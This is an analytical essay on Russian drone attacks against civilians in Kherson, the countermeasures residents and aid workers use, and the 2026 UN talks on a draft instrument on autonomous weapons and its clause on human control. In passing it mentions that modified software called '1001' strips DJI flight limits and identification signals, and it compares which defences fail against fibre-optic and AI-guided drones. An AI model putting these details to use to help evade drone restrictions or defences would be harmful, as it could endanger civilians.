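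The flight limits on DJI drones are easy to remove. Russian programmers distribute modified software, known as "1001", that disables them and hides the drone's identification signal. DJI's terms forbid such changes, but they will not deter a soldier who is willing to drop grenades on civilians. DJI could make its software harder to alter, but this would probably delay skilled programmers more than stop them.

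A force that builds its own drones has no built-in flight limits to remove. Sudoplatov, which calls itself a volunteer organisation, makes the VT-40 for the Russian military. It says the drone can carry 1.3 to 3 kg over 7 to 10 km, which is far enough to reach Kherson from the opposite bank. A small workshop can assemble the plywood Molniya. Builders can load such drones with free flight software that has no no-fly zones, and neither the Russian army nor its suppliers have any reason to add them. Flight limits therefore restrict hobbyists and careless users far more than soldiers.

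Manufacturers may be more useful after an attack than before it. Human Rights Watch asks them to help courts interpret flight logs, to let the public report misuse and to make authorised retailers act on those reports. A drone that crashes in Kherson may still carry a serial number and stored data that could help identify a supplier or a crew, though an army can erase the data and remove the labels.

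### How many drones get through

Officials in Kherson report high numbers of "attacks", but do not always say whether these include drones that defenders stopped. The most useful figures come from the regional administration, cited in Укрінформ's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. Russian forces launched over 5,600 drones at the region in the first week of June 2026, and Ukrainian forces "suppressed" 93 per cent of them. *Армія РФ за тиждень спрямувала на правобережжя Херсонщини понад 5600 дронів* (Бєлякова, 2026) gives a similar number of launches for late August.

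| Period | Area | Drones or attacks | Are stopped drones included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kherson city | 600 to 700 a week | Unclear | Poberezhnyi and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Kherson region | Almost 7,900 in the month, about 1,840 a week | Probably | Укрінформ |
| First week of June 2026 | Kherson region | Over 5,600 | Yes | Укрінформ |
| 24 to 30 August 2026 | Right bank of Kherson region | 5,694 | Probably, since it counts launches | Бєлякова |
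| October 2026 | Kherson region | Up to 6,500 a week | Unclear | Mukhina |

If defenders stopped 93 per cent of the 5,600 drones in the first week of June 2026, about 390 got through, or 56 a day.

A comparison with 2025 is rougher. In March 2025 the administration claimed to bring down up to 80 per cent of drones. If it still managed that in June, and the June total included the drones it stopped, about 370 a week got through. On those assumptions, launches tripled in a year while the number of drones getting through hardly changed. But "up to 80 per cent" describes the best result, so the number that got through in 2025 was probably higher. The same calculation would not work for Kherson city in March 2025, because the 600 to 700 attacks may be all the drones that came or only those that got through.

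The 93 per cent figure is an official claim by an administration that wants to reassure residents. It is also hard to reconcile with Укрінформ's report that drones steered by optical fibre make up between 10 and 50 per cent of the total, depending on the area. Jamming has no effect on these, so it could have stopped at most 90 per cent of all drones. Either gunners, interceptor drones and nets stopped many of the rest, or the claim is too high. If the true figure were 86 per cent, twice as many drones would be getting through as the administration claims.

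Russian crews also adapt. In July 2026 the commander of a Ukrainian interceptor crew told Radio Svoboda that Russian drones in Kherson region had begun to dive in a corkscrew. Another soldier said that drones flown this way are inaccurate but too fast to shoot down. Over a trench, this inaccuracy is mainly a disadvantage for the attacker, but over a town the drone may hit someone the operator was not aiming at. The tactic also makes work harder for investigators, who have treated a tumbling drone as a sign that its operator had lost control.

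### Why jamming fails against optical fibre

Jammers disrupt only radio signals, so they do not work on fibre-optic drones. These drones unwind a thin glass thread from a spool as they fly and exchange pulses of light with their operators through it. They also send no radio signal for a detector to pick up. Houses and trees cannot block the video signal, so the operator usually sees the target clearly until impact.

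The spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the thread can catch on a branch or break. But such drones work well over a river, where there are no trees or buildings to catch the thread.

| Defence | Radio-controlled drone | Fibre-optic drone | AI-guided drone with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Works on the frequencies it covers | No radio signal to detect | No radio signal to detect |
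| Jammer | Works on the frequencies it covers | No effect | No link to jam |
| Shotgun | Works at close range | Works at close range, and a shot may cut the thread | Possible, but fast drones are hard to hit |
| Net | Can stop a drone that flies into it | Can stop the drone or catch the thread | Can stop small drones, less certain for larger ones |

Military jamming mainly constrains crews with radio-controlled drones. It costs residents something too, because a jammed drone can fall and explode anywhere.

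Some civilians carry small jammers. These cover few frequencies and work only over a short distance, and the frequencies that Russian crews use are not public. A badly tuned jammer may disrupt Ukrainian drones instead. Any jammer can also attract an attack, because crews look for them and may take one on a car roof as proof that the car is military. A Russian channel made that argument after the attack on Andrii Pietukhov's evacuation van.

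### Shotguns, detectors and nets

Some people shoot at drones. Oleksandr Hordienko, a farmer in the Beryslav district of Kherson region, bought a ten-shot Turkish shotgun after drones began appearing over his fields. He told the news site Most that the gun could bring down a fibre-optic drone. A Russian drone killed him on 5 September 2025 while he was working in a field. People interviewed by Poberezhnyi and colleagues said that a drone is extremely hard to hit when it is moving or flying above 100 metres, so the shooter may have to wait until it is dangerously close.

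Poberezhnyi and colleagues argue that civilians who shoot or jam a drone in self-defence do not normally lose their legal protection. They cite guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if the act is likely to cause a certain level of harm, causes it directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. Bringing down a drone may cause the required harm, but somebody protecting himself is not trying to help an army. The argument is strongest for a farmer with a drone diving at him, and would be weaker for someone who regularly shot down drones on their way to a military position.

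Detectors are safer to use. A pocket model costs about $100 and warns of a radio-controlled drone nearby. Models that cost four or five times as much can also show the video from the drone's camera, so a driver can see whether the drone is following him or somebody else. A volunteer on an evacuation mission once used one to watch a drone trying to attack the car he was in. Detectors give people time to hide but do not constrain the operator, and they need replacing when crews change frequency.

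Public warnings have similar limits. Air-raid sirens do little against short-range drones and can drown out the buzzing that people listen for, so residents rely on Telegram channels instead. In Nikopol district, volunteers pointed cameras at the occupied riverbank, and in Kherson people report the drones they see or hear in a group chat. More than half of those interviewed by Poberezhnyi and colleagues considered such alerts important. But witnesses said the Kherson channels report only a small part of the attacks, so a street may be dangerous even when no alert has been posted.

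Nets obstruct any drone that has to reach a target beneath them, including one controlled through an optical cable. In Vyshchetarasivka, drones had disabled three of the village's four electricity substations before the authorities covered the last one with a net. A resident said that three drones tried to destroy the transformer and that utility workers hung a new net between the hits. The transformer survived only because the workers went out during the attack to replace the net.

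Local authorities have also hung nets over roads, and a volunteer in the Netherlands has sent netting once used for growing tulips. The netting is cheap, but it protects only people on the roads it covers, and a dropped grenade may still explode at the net and send fragments down on them. Drivers who have to keep to the netted roads become more predictable, so a gap in the net is especially dangerous.

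### Changed habits and evacuation

The most common defence is to go out less. Residents wait for rain, when drones fly less often, or stay indoors until a channel reports the sky is clear. They hang out their laundry at night and leave the grass long so the house looks abandoned. Some have stopped driving because crews attack cars so often, while others drive faster. A man near Bilozerka accelerated to 110 km/h and lost sight of the drone behind him after about two kilometres. Driving that fast on a damaged city street could kill him or a pedestrian.

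These habits don't stop drones from flying. They place the whole burden on the people under attack, most heavily on those who cannot run or hear well. Valeriy Sukhenko and Anastasia Rusol left Antonivka after drones destroyed their home and damaged their hearing, because they could no longer hear drones approaching.

Evacuation is the only measure that reliably takes people out of range. Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in mid-December, with 1,700 people leaving in the last six weeks of that period, according to figures that the city council gave Human Rights Watch. But the Commission found that the campaign was meant to drive civilians out, so evacuating a suburb saves lives but also gives the attackers what they want. The people who stay lose neighbours who helped them, as Sukhenko did by filling up cars for older residents. In November 2024 a local official estimated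 that older people made up 65 to 80 per cent of those still living in Antonivka and Dniprovskyi district.

Evacuation can also be dangerous unless nearby soldiers show some restraint. The ceasefire around Oleshky in October 2026 was meant to let civilians leave the town, but residents said Russian forces repeatedly broke it, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Conduct UAV Attacks in Kherson Region* (2026). These reports weaken the case that orders to hold fire caused the lull in civilian casualties, although crews may have obeyed such orders in some places and not others.

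### Effects on aid work

Aid workers cannot stay away, which is the safest of these defences. Volodymyr Mikhin, who delivers food and clothing in Kherson region, told Human Rights Watch that drones had attacked him three times between November 2023 and October 2024. He now listens for 15 minutes before leaving home and stops under trees along the way to listen again. This makes every delivery slower and leaves people waiting outside for food exposed for longer. The Commission found that drone crews had also attacked the places where people collect aid.

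Natalia Sergienko, who runs an aid organisation in Kherson, had two narrow escapes from drones within days of each other in late summer 2026. First a drone flew past her car before somebody shot it down. Then she heard one behind her near her organisation's headquarters and ran to a basement, she told ABC News. The city has put concrete shelters on some streets for people with no basement nearby.

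Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, spent two days in Kherson in August 2026. He travelled from Mykolaiv on a road that residents call the "Road of Death". He called the city "saturated by the use of drones against civilian areas" and warned that the growing use of drones threatened aid operations, according to JURIST. At one hospital he visited, drones had injured 70 per cent of the wounded patients. He also saw the damage from a drone strike on Kherson Hospital.

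The UN can also tell both armies a convoy's route in advance, as it did before drones hit its vehicles in May 2026. That prevents mistakes by soldiers who want to avoid hitting aid workers, but a crew that wants to attack the convoy could use the route to find it.

Drones can also carry aid. By late September 2026, the Ukrainian military had used them to fly four tonnes of food to people in Oleshky, according to regional authorities cited in *Ukrainian military delivers 4 tons of food to occupied Oleshky by drones* (Taradiuk, 2026). The region's governor said that Russian forces had tried to disrupt the deliveries. Jammers, nets and sales bans affect drones regardless of what they carry, so any measure that makes drones harder to obtain or fly can also hinder aid deliveries.

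## The draft treaty on autonomous weapons and its human control rule

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

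The group adopted those elements in September 2026. They are the closest thing to a draft treaty on autonomous weapons and include a clause on human control. But they are not binding, and in November the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the group's report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that this wording could cover sensors and software that merely might help a weapon find a target.

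Even this broad definition leaves out the drone that chased the vegetable seller Yurii around his van, because a person was flying it and chose him as the target. Comments by the British campaign group Article 36 (2024) show that a July 2024 draft explicitly excluded manually guided and remote weapons.

The draft definition might cover a more advanced drone even when it has a pilot. On the closing day, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, according to a United Nations transcript. On his reading, a drone whose software could find and attack targets by itself would count as autonomous even while a pilot was steering it.

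The AI-guided drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia probably falls within the definition. In den Bosch distinguished between a category of targets, within which the weapon chooses, and a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. Only a weapon that chooses within a category clearly meets the definition. A government could therefore argue that the drone falls outside it because the propane tanks at one named petrol station are a specific group. Negotiators would need to close this loophole, since almost any attacker can name a place and let software choose what to hit there.

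### The clause on human control

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which uses an abbreviation of the expert group's name, contains a full version of the clause. Under it, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States should take five measures to provide it:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses what the law requires.
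- Make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined area and to military objects.

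An earlier version of the rule was stronger. The November 2024 draft prohibited using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft only calls such control necessary. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that this wording did not make clear that a weapon without such control should be illegal.

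By July 2026 the draft no longer contained the restriction to military targets. In September delegations also changed the key phrase to "control and human judgment". The word order matters because "control" without "human" before it could include control by software. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty had asked states to link "human" to both "control" and "judgment". A United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

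Turkey declared on the closing day that the phrase set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. This weakens the case for treating the clause as a new obligation. When in den Bosch revised the draft in December 2025, he moved the clause from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

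The December draft does not use the word "meaningful", which campaigners prefer. One side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### The last day of the September session

The expert group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed for heavy cuts in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. This account comes from a Washington Post report, which 谭 (2026) summarises for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

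The cuts removed requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a human review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report does not fully reflect the progress in the talks but is still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

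Of the provisions cut, human review of targets would have mattered most in Ukraine. An operator cannot see what a drone with no radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, is about to strike. If states had made the review binding, they would in effect have outlawed such drones wherever they choose their own targets. The review would have made no difference to Yurii, because his attacker had already looked at him for nearly 40 seconds.

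In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted the report by consensus that night, with 4 September as the official date.

### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The convention's members had to decide in November whether to turn the elements into a treaty. More than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, supported negotiations based on the text, according to a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had signed a joint statement supporting such negotiations.

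The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer promised a treaty.

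Russia reportedly objected even to that. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries. In Løvold's account of the last night, the final refusals came from Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

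No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and support there has been much broader. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a second resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States supported the first resolution but opposed the second.

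These votes are good evidence that most governments want the talks to produce results, but not that they agree on a rule. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. It also recognises that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances, so states that doubt the need for a ban could vote for it.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. Groups of states did so for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and Ukraine moved to leave the landmine ban in 2025. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not bind the Russian army across the river from Kherson.

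### Where governments and campaigners stand

Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. In papers to the expert group, it has rejected "meaningful human control" as a term that has no legal content and politicises the talks, and has maintained that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. It does not argue that weapons need no control. Its crews in Kherson would have been in full control under almost any definition, so the attacks do not explain why Russia opposes the term.

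The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". A Pentagon directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to 谭, its 2023 version contained several provisions similar to those American diplomats had removed in Geneva. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

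The United Kingdom also holds that existing law is sufficient, according to the August 2026 essay on Slugger O'Toole. In a United Nations transcript, another delegation recalled that the UK had spoken in favour of "context appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is the least demanding of these words, since even someone who steers a drone into a vegetable stall is involved.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. These remain military objects, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers yesterday may carry only civilians today. After the conference failed, the ICRC's blog post *Machines should not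 make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

Stop Killer Robots also campaigns for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and regulate others. The campaign insisted in its March 2026 *Statement on Box V* that chains of command "will and must always be human".

If Russian forces replaced drone pilots with software, the ICRC's two proposals would protect people in Kherson more than the clause on human control would. One would make a drone programmed to look for cyclists illegal, whatever its programmers intended. The other would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, which would also protect vans and houses. Neither proposal would affect piloted drones.

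### A Kherson strike under the text

The draft treaty has little bearing on piloted drones, as the attack on Yurii shows. The table applies the December 2025 draft to that attack as if the definition covered the drone. It also applies the draft to the Zaporizhzhia strike for comparison.

| Provision | Piloted drone, Kherson market | AI-guided drone, Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Not covered | Probably covered |
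| Users can anticipate and limit the effects | Met, since the operator could see and steer | Doubtful, since nobody could see who was there |
| A person assesses what the law requires | Possible throughout the chase | Possible only before launch |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | One man and one flight | One petrol station and one flight |
| No change of mission without a person | Met | Apparently met |
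| Someone can stop the weapon, or it can disable itself | Met until the last moments | No link, and no known self-destruct function |
| Military objects only | Broken | Broken, unless the station supplied the army |
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Broken | Probably broken |

The operator meets the draft treaty's requirements for human control but breaks its rules on whom and what he may attack. The rule he broke most clearly, the ban on making civilians the object of attack, already binds him under Additional Protocol I.

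The convention already contains almost the same sentence in Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, which prohibits attacking civilians or civilian objects with such weapons. Russia is a party to the protocol, and the drone that set fire to a house in Dobra Nadiia with an incendiary device in July 2025 probably breached it. The existing prohibition did not prevent that attack, which is a reason to expect little from repeating it for another type of weapon.

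The draft's section on accountability comes closer to addressing what is missing in Kherson. It would require states to suppress violations involving autonomous weapons and set up effective internal procedures to investigate incidents. A Russian commander who applied those duties to piloted drones could have stopped crews that boasted of killing civilians. But Additional Protocol I already requires commanders to prevent and punish breaches, and the commanders in Kherson showed no sign of doing so.

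### Three accounts of meaningful control

Whether the operator had "meaningful" control depends on how the word is defined. The group Article 36, named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Richard Moyes listed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard.

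Yurii's attacker easily meets the elements that concern the drone and its use. The drone went where he steered it, he could see a man beside a van and boxes, and he could have turned away. He also meets the accountability element if it is enough that the law makes somebody answerable. But if somebody must actually hold him to account, there is no sign that his army has done so. On this stricter reading, the attack fell short of meaningful human control because of his army rather than how he used the drone.

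The ICRC treats control more as a set of practical limits than as a relationship between a person and a machine. It wants to restrict what a weapon attacks, where and for how long, and to require supervision by people who can deactivate it. A drone operator who attacks a vegetable van in Kherson meets the supervision requirement better than almost any user of an autonomous weapon could, but he fails the proposed limit on targets because the van is not a military objective by nature.

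A 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gives a more abstract account, with two conditions for human control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts of the situation. Under "tracing", its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its actions.

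The tracing condition is easy to apply in Kherson once investigators know who flew the drone. An operator who steers a bomb at someone knows what it will do, and he almost certainly knows that people condemn such attacks. The condition requires only that he understand their opinion, so it would not matter if he despised it.

The paper's tracking condition concerns the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and the most important one was that Yurii was a civilian. If the operator and the drone count as one system, that system failed the condition because it did not respond to that fact. If the operator's own reasons are the ones that count, he meets the condition, since the drone responded perfectly to them.

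Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person controls an act if the way he decides to act allows him to recognise and respond to reasons against it, even if he ignores them in that case. If control required heeding those reasons, nobody could be responsible for a deliberate murder. The operator therefore had enough control to be blameworthy, even if the system as a whole failed to track the right reasons.

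### Whether control should require a lawful aim

A definition of control that excludes deliberate attacks on civilians might seem better, because a government could then never present an attack like the one on Yurii as proper human control. The December draft leans towards such a definition, since it treats control as necessary to ensure compliance with the law. Article 36 (2025) called the link between control and compliance "central to the whole 'rolling text'".

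But writing lawful aims into the definition would cause a serious problem, because an investigator has to establish who controlled a weapon separately from whether the attack was legal. If control required a lawful aim, an operator who set out to murder a civilian would by definition not have been in control of the drone. His lawyer could then use the definition to contest his guilt, which rests largely on that control.

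It would also add little, since the laws of war already prohibit the aim. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature is more useful. The committee would put this limit in the control clause, but it concerns the object under attack. An inspector could therefore check whether a drone's software listed "bus" or "person" as a target without finding out what the programmer wanted.

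### The argument that control protects little

The essay on Slugger O'Toole uses Kherson to argue that the campaign for a treaty relies too heavily on human control to protect civilians. It argues that continuous human control "supplied the intent for the crime rather than preventing it" in the strikes that the UN Commission of Inquiry examined. The essay predicts that export controls and minimum standards for guidance systems will protect more civilians this decade than any agreed definition of autonomy. In support, it cites a 2026 study by Saba Sotoudehfar and colleagues on the dangers of cheap, poorly guided drones.

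The essay also cites contested reports that Israeli reviewers approved target lists generated by the Lavender and Gospel systems so quickly that the review meant little. A rule requiring more time and information could help in such cases, because a reviewer with a few seconds for each name lacks the time to judge. But Yurii's attacker had the time and probably enough information, and more of either would not have made him spare anyone.

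The suggestion about guidance standards is weaker. Better guidance helps an operator who is trying to avoid civilians, but in Kherson accurate drones let crews hit the civilians they had chosen to target. Export controls are more promising, though traders have easily evaded them.

Scholars have made similar arguments about human judgement more generally. In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and does not act out of anger, whereas psychological research shows that people often misperceive, reason badly and act in anger. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He found that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and warned that the policies can make flawed systems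 look legitimate.

The attacks in Kherson only partly support each argument. Heller and Green are mostly concerned with people who misjudge, whereas some drone operators seem to have understood the situation very well and attacked because of it. Supporters of human control will find this harder to answer, because better screens and training cannot fix it. But it does not support removing the operator either, because the people who would write the software's list of targets belong to the same army.

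### A necessary condition or a sufficient one

Supporters of a treaty can reply that they claimed only that human control is necessary for the lawful use of force, not that it is sufficient. The Kherson attacks are not a counterexample to that claim. The Slugger O'Toole contributor accepts a version of this reply and still supports a treaty.

Most of the legal wording fits the reply. The December draft describes control as "needed". Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March that accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". The group Article 36 wrote in 2024 that states must not permit any practice in the use of force that lacks it. The ICRC says predictability and testing help make control meaningful and "facilitate" compliance. In Asia Times, Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue that decisions to kill are justifiable only if humans make them. Santoni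 de Sio and van den Hoven present both their conditions as necessary.

The UK Ministry of Defence went further in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which described human control over British weapons as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight, authority and accountability". As a general claim this is wrong, because humans controlled the drones in Kherson and hardly any operator has been held accountable for the attacks. It may still be a fair ambition for an army whose own courts can try its soldiers.

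Campaigners and UN officials are more careful in legal submissions than in appeals to the public. Even the ICRC's working paper, though, ends with a call for warfare "governed by humans, not machines", when human control alone doesn't determine how a war is fought. Lennon's UN News article, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate 'killer robots'*, describes the attacks in Kherson early on, then turns to the case for banning autonomous weapons and quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that "someone has to be held accountable". A reader could easily conclude that autonomy was the problem in Kherson, although nobody in the article claims that human control would have saved the victims.

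The essay's criticism that negotiators rely on a single principle applies more to the public campaign than to the December draft, because the draft also covers testing, training, legal reviews and investigations. The draft's main limitation is that it would impose all of these duties only for autonomous weapons, although people attacked by piloted drones need the protection just as much.

The more modest claim that human control is necessary also needs defending. The attacks in Kherson cannot be used to test it, because that would require a comparison with weapons that nobody controls. The claim is doubtful for a warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over open sea, because there is nobody in the target area for an operator's judgement to protect. It is much more convincing for a drone sent to a petrol station, where only someone watching could have seen who was there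 and turned the drone away.
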